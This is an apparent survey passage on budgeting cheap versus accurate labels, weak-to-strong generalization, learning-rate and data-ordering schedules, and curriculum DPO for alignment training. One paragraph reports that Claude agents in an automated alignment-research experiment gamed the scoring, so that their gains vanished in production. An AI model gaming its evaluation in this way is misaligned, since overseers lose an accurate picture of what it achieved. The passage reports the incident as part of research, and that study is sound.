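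Larger models need fewer accurate labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, with weak labels that were right 70.2% of the time. Even 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. For that model, they found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying.

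The paper describes this as weak evidence that the mixed regime moves to smaller budgets as models grow. OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which may have made exam questions especially easy for it. These runs also lacked early stopping, because OpenAI's service did not offer it. But if the trend holds, today's far stronger models have little use for weak labels on tasks this familiar, and how to split a budget matters mainly for tasks that are rare in pretraining or very hard to judge.

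### How a strong model learns from weak labels

A strong model can learn from weak labels and end up more accurate than the model that made them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave this effect its name. They were interested in a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used small models as stand-ins for the people. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

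PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on true labels and 75% when trained on weak ones. Training on weak labels then recovers 15 of the 30 points between the weak model's score and the strong model's best score, so the PGR is 50%.

Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On OpenAI's comparisons of ChatGPT responses, strong preference models typically recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging for alignment, where preference models are one of the main uses of staged training. Mallen and Belrose took their tasks from the language set, where weak labels had worked well, so a developer buying labels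 for a preference model may need a larger share of accurate ones than their table suggests.

First training the preference model to predict the text of the responses, without labels, raised the PGR by another 10 to 20 points. A similar addition had helped Askell and colleagues' models learn from votes.

Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input while the model stays fixed. On a set of language tasks, a probe trained on true labels reached 72%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on true labels, it reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The weak labels had evidently made the right answers easier to extract from the activations, even though many of the labels were wrong. This fits the results in the mixed regime, where a small number of accurate labels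 can improve a model a lot after it has been trained on weak ones.

Too much training on weak labels undoes some of the benefit. When the strong model was much larger than the weak one, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked added about 15 points of PGR compared with training to the end, while stopping based on weak labels added only about 5. Burns and colleagues consider it cheating to use true labels this way, because nobody has any in their scenario. A developer with a mixed budget does have some and could set a few aside to decide when to end the first stage. Mallen and Belrose did not try this, since they drew the checking labels in each stage from the same source as the training labels.

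A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training too long. It adds that the weak model should be both accurate and well calibrated, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

Later methods try to use only the weak labels that help. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a weak label only when a classifier predicts that the strong model can't already answer the question. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a learned filter to select which weak labels to keep. In strategy games, strong models trained on the selected labels did better than models trained on the same number of true labels in 8 of 12 comparisons. With only 500 examples, training on either kind of label failed almost completely. The filter must be trained on accurately labelled examples from other tasks, so the budget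 still has to cover some accurate labels.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that the value of a source of weak labels depends on how its errors interact with the way the strong model learns. Two equally accurate sources can therefore differ in value, and a developer can't tell from unlabelled data alone which is better. All the paper's experiments use synthetic data.

Better training methods could make weak labels much more valuable, but the most impressive result so far did not last. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment that took its weak labels from a chat version of the small Qwen model Mallen and Belrose had used. Two human researchers spent a week on methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. However, Anthropic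 also found that the agents gamed the scoring in unexpected ways, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. Developers would hardly need accurate labels if the 97% result held in general.

Errors in human labels may be harder for a strong model to overcome than errors in a small model's labels. Burns and colleagues found that larger models copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes are hard for a strong model to predict. Human mistakes should be easier to predict, since language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. A strong model trained on labels from hurried or biased people might therefore learn to give the answers those people would give. The expensive labels could share the bias if similar people made them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*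 (2025) proves that combining two biased sources of data generally does not recover the truth.

The budget results cover only questions with two possible answers, and writing a good response may require a different split. The tests contained too many errors to show which labels would best take a model beyond 99% accuracy, a level that some safety checks may need. The budgets also leave out the 8,000 accurate labels used to train the small model. At $1 each, these would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. This omission doesn't matter if the small model only stands in for another cheap source, such as crowd workers, but a developer who copied the procedure exactly would be better off using the 8,000 labels directly.

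### Can developers leave out the cheap data?

Some researchers have argued that a small, carefully curated dataset is enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and they tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

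Three quarters of the LIMA dataset came cheaply from Stack Exchange, Reddit and wikiHow. The researchers took top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10 and used automatic rules to remove those that were very short, very long or written in the first person. They wrote only 200 of the dataset's answers themselves. LIMA used votes to select a few good answers, whereas preference model pretraining uses them to form millions of pairs. In tests with a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to sixteen times as much filtered data brought no improvement.

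But a small dataset leaves gaps. LIMA's training data contained 13 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an adversarial prompt can often produce a poor answer. No run used a large dataset first and the 1,000 examples second, so we can't tell from their work whether a cheap first stage would have made LIMA better.

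People's preferences may also be the wrong measure of what a model has learned. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On new maths problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers by the method used for LIMA, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time, evidently because the LIMA copy's answers were chattier.

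They also trained models on growing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. In the maths and multi-step tests, about 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of format, but errors of reasoning kept falling as the data grew. Across all four areas, accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. The law has to break down before accuracy reaches 100%, but within the range they tested, more data kept helping. So a thousand examples may be enough to teach a model how an assistant should sound and still be far too few to teach it a skill.

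Two reasoning projects in 2025 seemed to contradict this. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked solutions, which raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 hard maths problems, from 26.7% to 50.0%. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples and reached 57.1%. Training on 114,000 examples from another collection gave 50.2%, and training on 100,000 from a third gave 6.5%, lower than before fine-tuning. The 6.5% result is another sign that a badly chosen large dataset can do harm. But the three datasets also differ in their problems and in who or what wrote the solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

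The s1 project allows a cleaner comparison, because the researchers trained one model on 1,000 examples chosen from a pool of 59,000 and another on the whole pool.

| Training data for s1 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. The other 58,000 examples added almost nothing, with a difference of one problem on AIME. Choosing examples well mattered more, although the gap between chosen and random examples on AIME was only four problems.

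Training on the small dataset took 7 hours on a graphics processor instead of 394, but it didn't save any labelling. To choose the 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues had a Google model write solutions to all 59,000 questions, then discarded every question that either of two Qwen models answered correctly. Ye and colleagues likewise started from tens of millions of candidate problems. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct, and the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason at length. These are weak labels by the standards of Mallen and Belrose, but a small number of them worked well because the model was learning a way of working rather than a set of answers.

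Critics argue that such models needed few examples because they had already seen a great deal of related material, and both teams offer the same explanation. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, which fine-tuning merely activated. Ye and colleagues tested the idea by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, on the same 817 examples. It has the same design and size as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its pretraining included less good mathematical data. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and about 60% on MATH500, compared with 94.8%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had also been through its makers' own instruction tuning, so the thousand examples were the last stage of a long process, and other people had already paid for the large, cheap stage.

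*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the dispute over the hypothesis to vague terms. Supporters variously point out that a model needs few examples, few changed parameters or only a good prompt, while critics show that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more data. The paper instead measures how long a program must be to get a given level of performance from a model. Pretraining can make strong performance possible with a long program, and later training makes the necessary program much shorter. Both sides can therefore be right, because fine-tuning may add few new abilities and still benefit from a lot of data by making existing abilities far easier to use.

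For some tasks, developers may even be able to do without expensive labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another. Training on these labels matched training on correct ones in a test of truthfulness and on school maths problems, and it beat training on crowd workers' labels for general helpfulness. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels, and it performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. The method draws every label from the model itself, so it is unlikely to work for human preferences that the model did not pick up in pretraining, and developers still have to pay for labels that capture those preferences.

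## Why put the best data last, and when does that waste it?

The main argument for putting the best data last is that a model trained in small steps gradually forgets earlier examples, so the last ones it sees usually influence it most. But developers tend to shrink the steps as training goes on, so the model may have almost stopped learning by the time it sees the best data.

### One parameter and a hundred labels

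A model with a single parameter already behaves this way. Suppose the parameter θ has to estimate an unknown number, and every label is that number plus random noise. After each label y, the model moves a fraction η of the way towards it:

θ ← θ + η (y − θ)

The fraction η is the step size, which in a real model depends largely on the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1 and there are 100 labels. Eighty are cheap, with a noise variance of 1, and 20 are carefully made, with a noise variance of 0.1.

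The final θ is a weighted average of the labels. The last label has a weight of 0.1, and each earlier one has 0.9 times the weight of the label after it. The weight falls to 0.035 ten places before the last label and 0.012 twenty places before it. The variance of the final error is the sum of each label's squared weight times its noise variance. It comes to about 0.006 if the careful labels come last, 0.043 if they are spread evenly among the cheap ones and 0.053 if they come first. A hundred cheap labels would also give 0.053, so careful labels are wasted at the start.

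The step size could instead shrink, with the model moving all the way to the first label, half of the way to the second, a third of the way to the third and so on. θ is then always the plain average of the labels so far, so every label ends up with the same weight and the error variance is 0.0082 in any order. Most of the staged run's sevenfold advantage over the mixed run therefore came from using fixed steps of 0.1, which are too large for such noisy labels.

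The estimate improves further if each careful label gets ten times the weight of a cheap one, because its noise variance is a tenth as large. The error variance then falls to 0.0036, again regardless of the order of the labels. When the careful labels come last, the step size must fall to 1/80 by the end of the cheap labels, jump to 1/9 at the first careful label, and then fall to 1/28 by the last one.

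If label errors are only random noise, the right step sizes make the order irrelevant. But cheap labels are often wrong in the same direction, as when forum voters favour longer answers. Suppose every cheap label is too high by the same amount. Training on twenty careful labels at the end, with η at 0.1, leaves 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of this bias in θ. Plain averaging leaves 80%, and weighting careful labels ten times as heavily, which was best for random noise, leaves 29%. If the bias is 0.5, half the standard deviation of the noise in a cheap label, the expected squared error is about 0.010 for the staged run and 0.168 for the plain average.

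Staging works here because training on the careful labels overwrites what the model learned from the cheap ones. Each careful label removes a tenth of the remaining error, so a bias twice as large takes about seven more careful labels to reduce to the same level. This fits the experiment with two-letter symbols by Askell and colleagues, where models needed more second-stage pairs when their first ranking was more scrambled. The single parameter gets only a rough starting point from the cheap labels, but a language model also learns things from them that are worth keeping, and training on the careful labels can erase those too.

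### Noise, signal and batch size

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, worked out the best placement for a model with many parameters. They were interested in midtraining, a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller, curated body of text. Their theory concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. After training for a time T, the expected error is, up to constant factors,

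error ≈ T^(−s) + η ∫₀ᵀ K(T − t) × σ²(t) / b(t) dt

K(a) = (a + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))

Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the constant learning rate η. The first term is the signal the model has not yet learned. It shrinks during training, more slowly on harder problems, which have a smaller s.

The second term adds up the noise from every moment of training. σ²(t) is the noise variance of the data at time t, and b(t) is the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each update, so larger batches cancel out more of the noise. K(a) is the share of the noise that remains after time a. The number β, which is greater than 1, describes how quickly the features decline in importance. If β is 2, noise of age 99 has a thousandth of the effect of new noise. Forgetting follows a power law here, so old noise fades more slowly than in the one-parameter model.

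Suppose a developer has fixed the batch sizes and must decide where to use a limited amount of clean data. Zhu and colleagues show that one clean example at time t is worth

K(T − t) / b(t)²

One factor of b appears because a large batch already cancels much of the noise, and the other because it uses up more of the scarce examples at each step. The best schedule uses only clean data where this value is above some threshold and only noisy data where it is below. Mixing the two is never better, because the error changes in proportion to the share of clean data. With a constant batch size, the value is highest at the end of training, so the clean data should come last.

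If the batch size instead grows in proportion to the square root of K(T − t), the value is the same at every moment, and Zhu and colleagues prove that placement makes no difference. The growing batch cancels more noise when new noise would do the most damage. Shrinking the step size has a similar effect in the one-parameter model, where order also stops mattering.

The theory is more useful when the developer can also choose the batch sizes. If s is greater than 1 − 1/β, noise is the main obstacle. The clean data can then go anywhere in training, but its batch size should be smaller in proportion to its noise. Data with a tenth of the noise variance should get a tenth of the batch size, which gives ten times as many updates from the same examples without adding noise per unit of training time. The jump from 1/80 to 1/9 in the one-parameter model happens for the same reason.

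If s is less than 1 − 1/β, the model mainly needs more updates, so the batch should be as small as the hardware allows for most of training. The batch can't shrink further when the clean data arrives, so the clean data is most useful at the end, where it limits the noise from the last updates. The batch should grow only near the end of the clean data.

In simulated regressions of the two cases, the error fell with the amount of data at exponents of −0.81 and −0.51, close to the predicted −0.80 and −0.50. This mainly confirms the mathematics, since the simulations share the theory's assumptions. There is some reason to apply the theory to language models too. Li, Wang and colleagues report in *Optimal Learning-Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* that the underlying framework, without differences in data quality, accurately models how the loss falls in language model pretraining.

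For alignment, the most important assumption is that noisy data is correct on average. Forum votes and a small model's labels are often biased, and then the finding that placement makes no difference fails, even in the one-parameter model.

### A batch size that drops when better data arrives

Zhu and colleagues turned the theory into a recipe called Drop-Stable-Rampup. When midtraining begins, the developer cuts the batch size, keeps it low for a while and then raises it. They tested the batch size cut on a language model with 15 billion parameters that uses 2.4 billion of them at a time. Some runs continued on ordinary pretraining data and others switched to curated data. The table gives average scores on 14 tests.

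| Batch size (4k before the change) | Ordinary data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4k | 32.60 | 46.68 |
| Rises from 4k to 8k | 33.79 | 47.71 |
| Drops to 1k, then rises to 8k | 33.24 | 49.07 |

Dropping the batch size beat a steady rise only when the data improved, as the theory predicts. The drop also produces more updates, which might have explained the gain. To check this, the researchers kept the batch size at 2k throughout the curated data. That run made more updates than any of the others but scored only 46.94.

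After the researchers tuned the length of the low phase, the full recipe scored 51.46, compared with 49.76 for the best conventional schedule in the comparison. The recipe was ahead on 13 of the 14 tests. It gained most in mathematics, scoring 69.8% rather than 65.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers tuned the length on data from two of the 14 tests, but every length they tried beat the conventional schedules on average.

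They then repeated the comparison on public data, splitting training into three equal phases so that there was nothing to tune. The recipe raised the average from 15.2 to 18.5 for a 600-million-parameter model and from 23.4 to 28.7 for a larger one. Training took 10 to 20% longer because small batches use the hardware less efficiently.

These runs all put the curated data last, so they do not compare one placement with another. They do show that a model can get more from curated data when the training settings change along with the data.

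### Learning-rate decay weakens the last examples

Most developers shrink the updates as training proceeds by decaying the learning rate, which is nearly the opposite of dropping the batch size when the best data arrives. Decay makes sense when the data is in random order, because large early updates move the model away from its random starting point and small late ones average out the noise. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that lowering the learning rate linearly to zero consistently beat other schedules at the peak rates that worked best. In one case, a model trained this way reached a lower loss than one trained on two and a half times as much data with a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

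To see how step-size decay affects training on staged data, suppose the one-parameter model uses a step size of 0.1 for the first 80 labels and 0.01 for the last 20. The table gives the variance of the final error.

| Position of the 20 careful labels | Step size always 0.1 | Step size 0.01 for the last 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| Evenly among the others | 0.043 | 0.030 |
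| Labels 61 to 80 | 0.052 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.006 | 0.035 |

Putting the careful labels last is by far the best choice when the step size is constant. When the step size drops late in training, this order is worse than mixing the careful labels evenly with the cheap ones, because each careful label moves θ by only 1% of the distance. With the late drop, 82% of any bias from the cheap labels also remains, compared with 12% at the constant step size.

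Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) found this conflict in real language models, in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. A classifier scored the documents for quality, and some runs used them in order from worst to best. With a constant learning rate, these runs reached a much lower loss on high-quality text than runs in random order. The advantage shrank as the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value, and almost vanished under standard schedules. In the standard setting, the learning rate fell to 1/300 of its peak, so the best documents arrived when the updates were smallest.

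A constant learning rate solves only part of the problem, because it leaves the model noisier. Luo and colleagues therefore saved six copies of the model late in training and averaged their weights, giving later copies more influence. This removes noise without making the updates smaller. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests.

| Training | Random order | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate decays to near zero | 50.56% | 50.34% |
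| Constant learning rate, averaged copies | 49.94% | 50.95% |

Neither change helped without the other, and together they gained only 0.4 points over the ordinary method. The documents were already the best tenth of a larger collection, which left little variation in quality to sort by. In a test closer to midtraining, the model was trained on 29 billion tokens of unfiltered text and then 5 billion of filtered text. Sorting within both parts and averaging the copies gained 1.2 points over shuffling within each part and using decay. Sorting only the filtered part gained nothing.

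A milder decay also worked. Runs on data sorted by quality did best when the learning rate ended at about a third of its peak. Adding weight averaging to a moderate decay gave the largest gain, 1.64 points. Luo and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple two-parameter model. If the learning rate decays over the last 10% of the sorted data, more data can't bring the error below a fixed level. With a suitably shorter decay, or with averaging, eight times as much data cuts the error to about a quarter.

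In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the Chinese video site Bilibili. They found that using curated data in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then. When the rate followed a cosine curve, which falls throughout training, the model scored slightly below one trained without the curated data at the end.

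### When should the decay begin?

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varies both schedules in more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters, already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, trained on 21 billion more tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematical text. In some runs, all the mathematical text came in a final stage that contained nothing else. Other runs introduced the same amount earlier and mixed it with web text until the end.

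The ranking of these data schedules reversed when the learning-rate schedule changed. When the learning rate decayed throughout the extra training, the runs that introduced the mathematics earlier and mixed it with web text ended with a lower loss on mathematical text. With a constant learning rate, the best two-stage run ended with a stage of pure mathematics. The reversal occurred at all three amounts of mathematics and in a larger model of a different design. Mixing in old data can also reduce forgetting, but here it improved performance on the new data, and only because it let training on that data start while the learning rate was high.

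The paper explains the reversal with a theory that divides the remaining error into bias and noise. The bias is what the model still has to learn from the curated data. It depends on the curated data's total learning rate, which is the sum over all steps of the learning rate times the share of curated data. In the one-parameter model, 20 steps of 0.1 and 200 steps of 0.01 both add up to 2, and they leave 12% and 13% of the original bias. Later updates on curated data help to remove the noise.

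With a constant learning rate, the learning rate summed over the curated data's training steps is the same wherever that data is placed. Placement affects only the noise, and placing the curated data late removes the most. With a decaying learning rate, moving some curated data earlier raises the sum, which can justify a little more noise. Under further assumptions, the best schedule starts with only web text, then mixes in a growing share of curated text, and ends with only curated text. Zhu and colleagues derived an all-or-nothing schedule because their clean and noisy data teach the same thing, whereas here the curated data teaches something that the web text lacks.

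Developers can also keep the curated data last and change when the learning rate decay starts. In each of 19 sets of runs, the researchers held the data schedule fixed and varied the start of the decay. The best decay always covered only the last 10 to 40% of training on the curated data. It beat both a constant learning rate and a decay that started at the same time as the curated data.

| Model | Sudden switch to curated data | Gradual increase |
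|---|---|---|
| 630 million parameters | last 40% | last 20% |
| 3 billion parameters, only some in use at a time | last 20% | last 10% |

A gradual increase takes twice as long to use the same amount of curated data, so the best decay lasts about the same number of steps in both columns.

This result seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' advice to avoid deep decay, probably because the data differ. When documents are sorted strictly by quality, the best ones always fall within the decay. A curated dataset in random order has equally good examples throughout, so most of them can get large updates and only the rest fall within the decay. The second case is closer to staged fine-tuning. It also resembles both Drop-Stable-Rampup and the best step sizes in the one-parameter model, where the model makes large updates when the good data arrives and smaller ones at the end.

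The paper compares schedules by their loss on curated text. In most runs where the decay did not limit learning from the mathematics data, lower loss on mathematics came with higher loss on web text. A developer who cares about both may prefer a different schedule.

### Sometimes the best place is before the end

If the learning-rate schedule is already fixed, the best data may belong somewhere in the middle. In one case in the one-parameter table, the step size drops after label 80, and careful labels work best just before the drop. They can move θ a long way there, and the 20 cheap labels that follow can hardly move it back.

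Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, developed a way to find where good data should go. They measure a fully trained model's loss on each batch of its training data, in the order the model saw them, and call the result a training re-evaluation curve. All the batches come from the same mixture, so a low loss at some point suggests that the model has retained more from that part of training. They hypothesize that good data should go where the curve is lowest.

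They tested this by pretraining ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mixture rich in code. Each copy saw the code-rich text in a different tenth of training. In one set of runs, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The re-evaluation curve was lowest before this drop, and the copy that saw the code-rich text at that point had the lowest loss on code. Someone going by the ordinary training loss might have placed the special data after the drop, where that loss fell steadily. The lowest point of the re-evaluation curve also matched the best tenth under two smoother learning-rate schedules.

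Training a large model once to find out how to train it again would be impractical, so Bergsma and colleagues predict the curve in advance. Most developers of language models use the optimiser AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step by an amount that depends on a setting λ, the weight decay. The final weights can therefore be written as a moving average of all the updates. The update at step i has the weight

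c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × (1 − η_(i+2) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where η_i is the learning rate at step i and T is the last step. The labels in the one-parameter model have weights of exactly this form, with the step size in place of η λ. The formula for the re-evaluation curve also includes a factor that reduces the influence of early updates, because the model has changed so much since then that they are no longer as useful. The predicted shapes had a correlation of about 0.98 with the real ones in models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

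The method may explain a puzzling result from Meta, which trained two Llama 3 models on the GSM8K training problems at the end of pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model improved a great deal on similar problems, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not improve. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final phase contained only about three updates, at a learning rate that was already tiny and falling to zero. It could hardly have learned anything from those problems, however good they were. The larger model may also have had less to gain from them, so the calculation doesn't prove that the schedule was the only cause.

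In a last experiment, they continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model on 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion from a mixture with extra mathematics. Placing this mixture in the middle of the phase worked better than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The effects were small. At the highest learning rate, the model was worse on mathematical text than before the extra training, even with the better placement.

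### What carries over to alignment fine-tuning

These results come from pretraining and midtraining, where the models learned to predict text from billions of tokens and usually trained on each example once. A second stage of alignment training may have only a few thousand examples, and developers often train on them several times. None of these experiments compares data schedules for preference models, SFT or DPO.

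A second stage can correct the first only if its updates are large or numerous enough, whatever the quality of its labels. The usual practice of starting a new learning-rate schedule for each stage helps, because the later data is not limited to the low rate at the end of the earlier schedule. In the Bilibili model, for example, the learning rate fell from 0.0005 to 0.000005 during pretraining, and SFT then used a rate of 0.00001, twice the final pretraining rate.

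If a developer sorts examples within one fine-tuning run, the learning rate doesn't restart before the best data. If it falls in a straight line to zero, the last fifth of the examples receives 4% of the learning rate summed over the run. Under a cosine curve that ends at zero, it receives 1.3%. Li and colleagues used a cosine schedule for a single pass of DPO, which is a reasonable choice for pairs in random order. If they had saved their best pairs for the end of that run, those pairs would have had little influence. When an experiment finds no benefit from putting the best data last, the low learning rate may therefore be the reason.

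Even with a separate schedule, a second stage can change the model too little. Askell and colleagues trained on human comparisons at a tenth of the learning rate they had used for forum votes. In the one-parameter model, the same reduction would leave most of the bias in place after 20 labels. A real second stage has many more updates, so this doesn't show that theirs was too weak. But a low learning rate does preserve what the model learned in the first stage, including its mistakes. A developer who splits a labelling budget between cheap and carefully made labels should therefore tune the second stage's learning rate for each split.

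Preference training also differs from the one-parameter model, in which every label pulls θ towards it. The Bradley-Terry loss mostly corrects pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Carefully labelled pairs that the model already ranks correctly will therefore do little to remove a bias from the first stage, even if they come last and the learning rate is high. Removing the bias takes pairs that the bias causes the model to rank wrongly. For a bias towards long responses, these could be pairs of a good short response and a bad long one.

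The specific recommendations are less certain to transfer. A decay over the last 10 to 40% of the second stage is a sensible starting point, but that range comes from models trained on billions of tokens of mathematics or code. Even there, the best length differed by a factor of two between two model designs. The case for small batches may also be weaker, since fine-tuning batches are often small already. But alignment data has a reason for late placement that isn't included in the theories. Cheap preference labels often contain a bias that the careful labels contradict, and in the one-parameter model, staging has its clearest advantage over averaging in this case.

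The order of the pretraining data may still matter after fine-tuning. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. One saw its later pretraining data in random order with a decaying learning rate. The other saw better documents later, finished at a constant learning rate and was averaged from six late checkpoints. After identical SFT, the second version scored 68.7% against 66.9% on GSM8K in one setting and 76.1% against 74.1% in another with more data. After SFT on a broad mixture, it led by 1.2 points on average over 15 tests and by 1.4 points on an instruction-following test.

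The benefit therefore persisted after fine-tuning, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data order from those of the learning rate and averaging. In tests before fine-tuning, changing only the order added 1.2 points even with decay, more than the earlier work suggests. The researchers warn that the later data may have contained some test questions, which could account for part of that gain, but they think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage after fine-tuning.

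How one stage ends can also affect how well the next one works. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models whose learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining consistently did better after SFT than models whose rate had decayed. The researchers attribute this to decay leaving models in sharper minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. If the same is true between two stages of fine-tuning, developers should decay the learning rate only in the second stage, when training on the high-quality data.

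## Does ordering preference pairs from clear to subtle improve alignment?

Models trained on clear preference pairs before subtle ones have often done better than models trained on the same pairs in random order, but whether the order caused the improvement is less certain. In most of these experiments, the researchers also replaced the reference model between stages, or a smaller share of the training used the hardest pairs. Either change could raise the scores by itself.

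### Replacing the reference model between stages

The best-known method of this kind is Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues introduced in 2024. It turns four ranked responses to each prompt into three pairs with shrinking margins. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, DPO trains on the easy pair from every prompt first, then the medium pairs, then the hard pairs, in random order within each stage. After each stage, the model becomes the reference model for the next.

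A similar method exists for image generation. In *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), a reward model ranks several images for each prompt, and training moves from pairs far apart in the ranking to pairs close together. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) also increases the image model's capacity during training.

To see what replacing the reference model does, let γ measure how strongly a model favours the preferred response:

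γ = log( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) )

The DPO loss for one pair is then

loss = −log sigmoid( β × (γ_model − γ_reference) )

Suppose β is 0.1 and γ starts at 0 for both models, so the loss starts at 0.69. Once training has raised γ_model to 30, the loss is 0.05 and the pair's weight in the gradient is a tenth of its original value. If the trained model then becomes the reference, both the loss and the weight return to their starting values. γ_model has to reach 60 to bring the loss down to 0.05 again, and 90 in a third stage. With the original reference, the loss at 90 would be about 0.0001, and the weight would have been near zero long before that.

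Each stage uses different pairs, but some of what the model learns carries over to pairs it hasn't seen. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the preference data into chunks, trains on one after another and replaces the reference model each time. The model's average γ on UltraFeedback rose from −38.6 before training to −25.1 after training on a different dataset. The paper describes γ_reference as a lower bound that rises with each stage, but it is a target rather than a strict bound, because the loss pushes the model above it without guaranteeing that every pair gets there.

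Replacing the reference model after each stage also lets the trained model move further from its starting point. In DPO's derivation, the optimal model multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. If that model becomes the next reference, training multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again. Three stages that learn the same score r give a total factor of e^(3r/β), the same as one stage with β a third as large. The equivalence is rough because real training stops short of the optimum and the stages don't learn exactly the same score. Still, a fair test of a staged method should include ordinary DPO with a smaller β.

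Kim and colleagues used a different control to test whether replacing the reference model is enough without ordering the data. They started with SOLAR 10.7B, which had already been through SFT, and trained it on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and 60,000 from UltraFeedback. OpenOrca came first because the starting model ranked more of its pairs correctly. For the control, they divided all the pairs between the stages at random. The table shows the average score on four multiple-choice tests and the score on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

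| Training | Average | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.51 | 58.80 |
| DPO on all pairs at once | 72.67 | 67.90 |
| Staged DPO, pairs divided at random | 72.56 | 67.81 |
| Staged DPO, OpenOrca then UltraFeedback | 74.31 | 72.45 |

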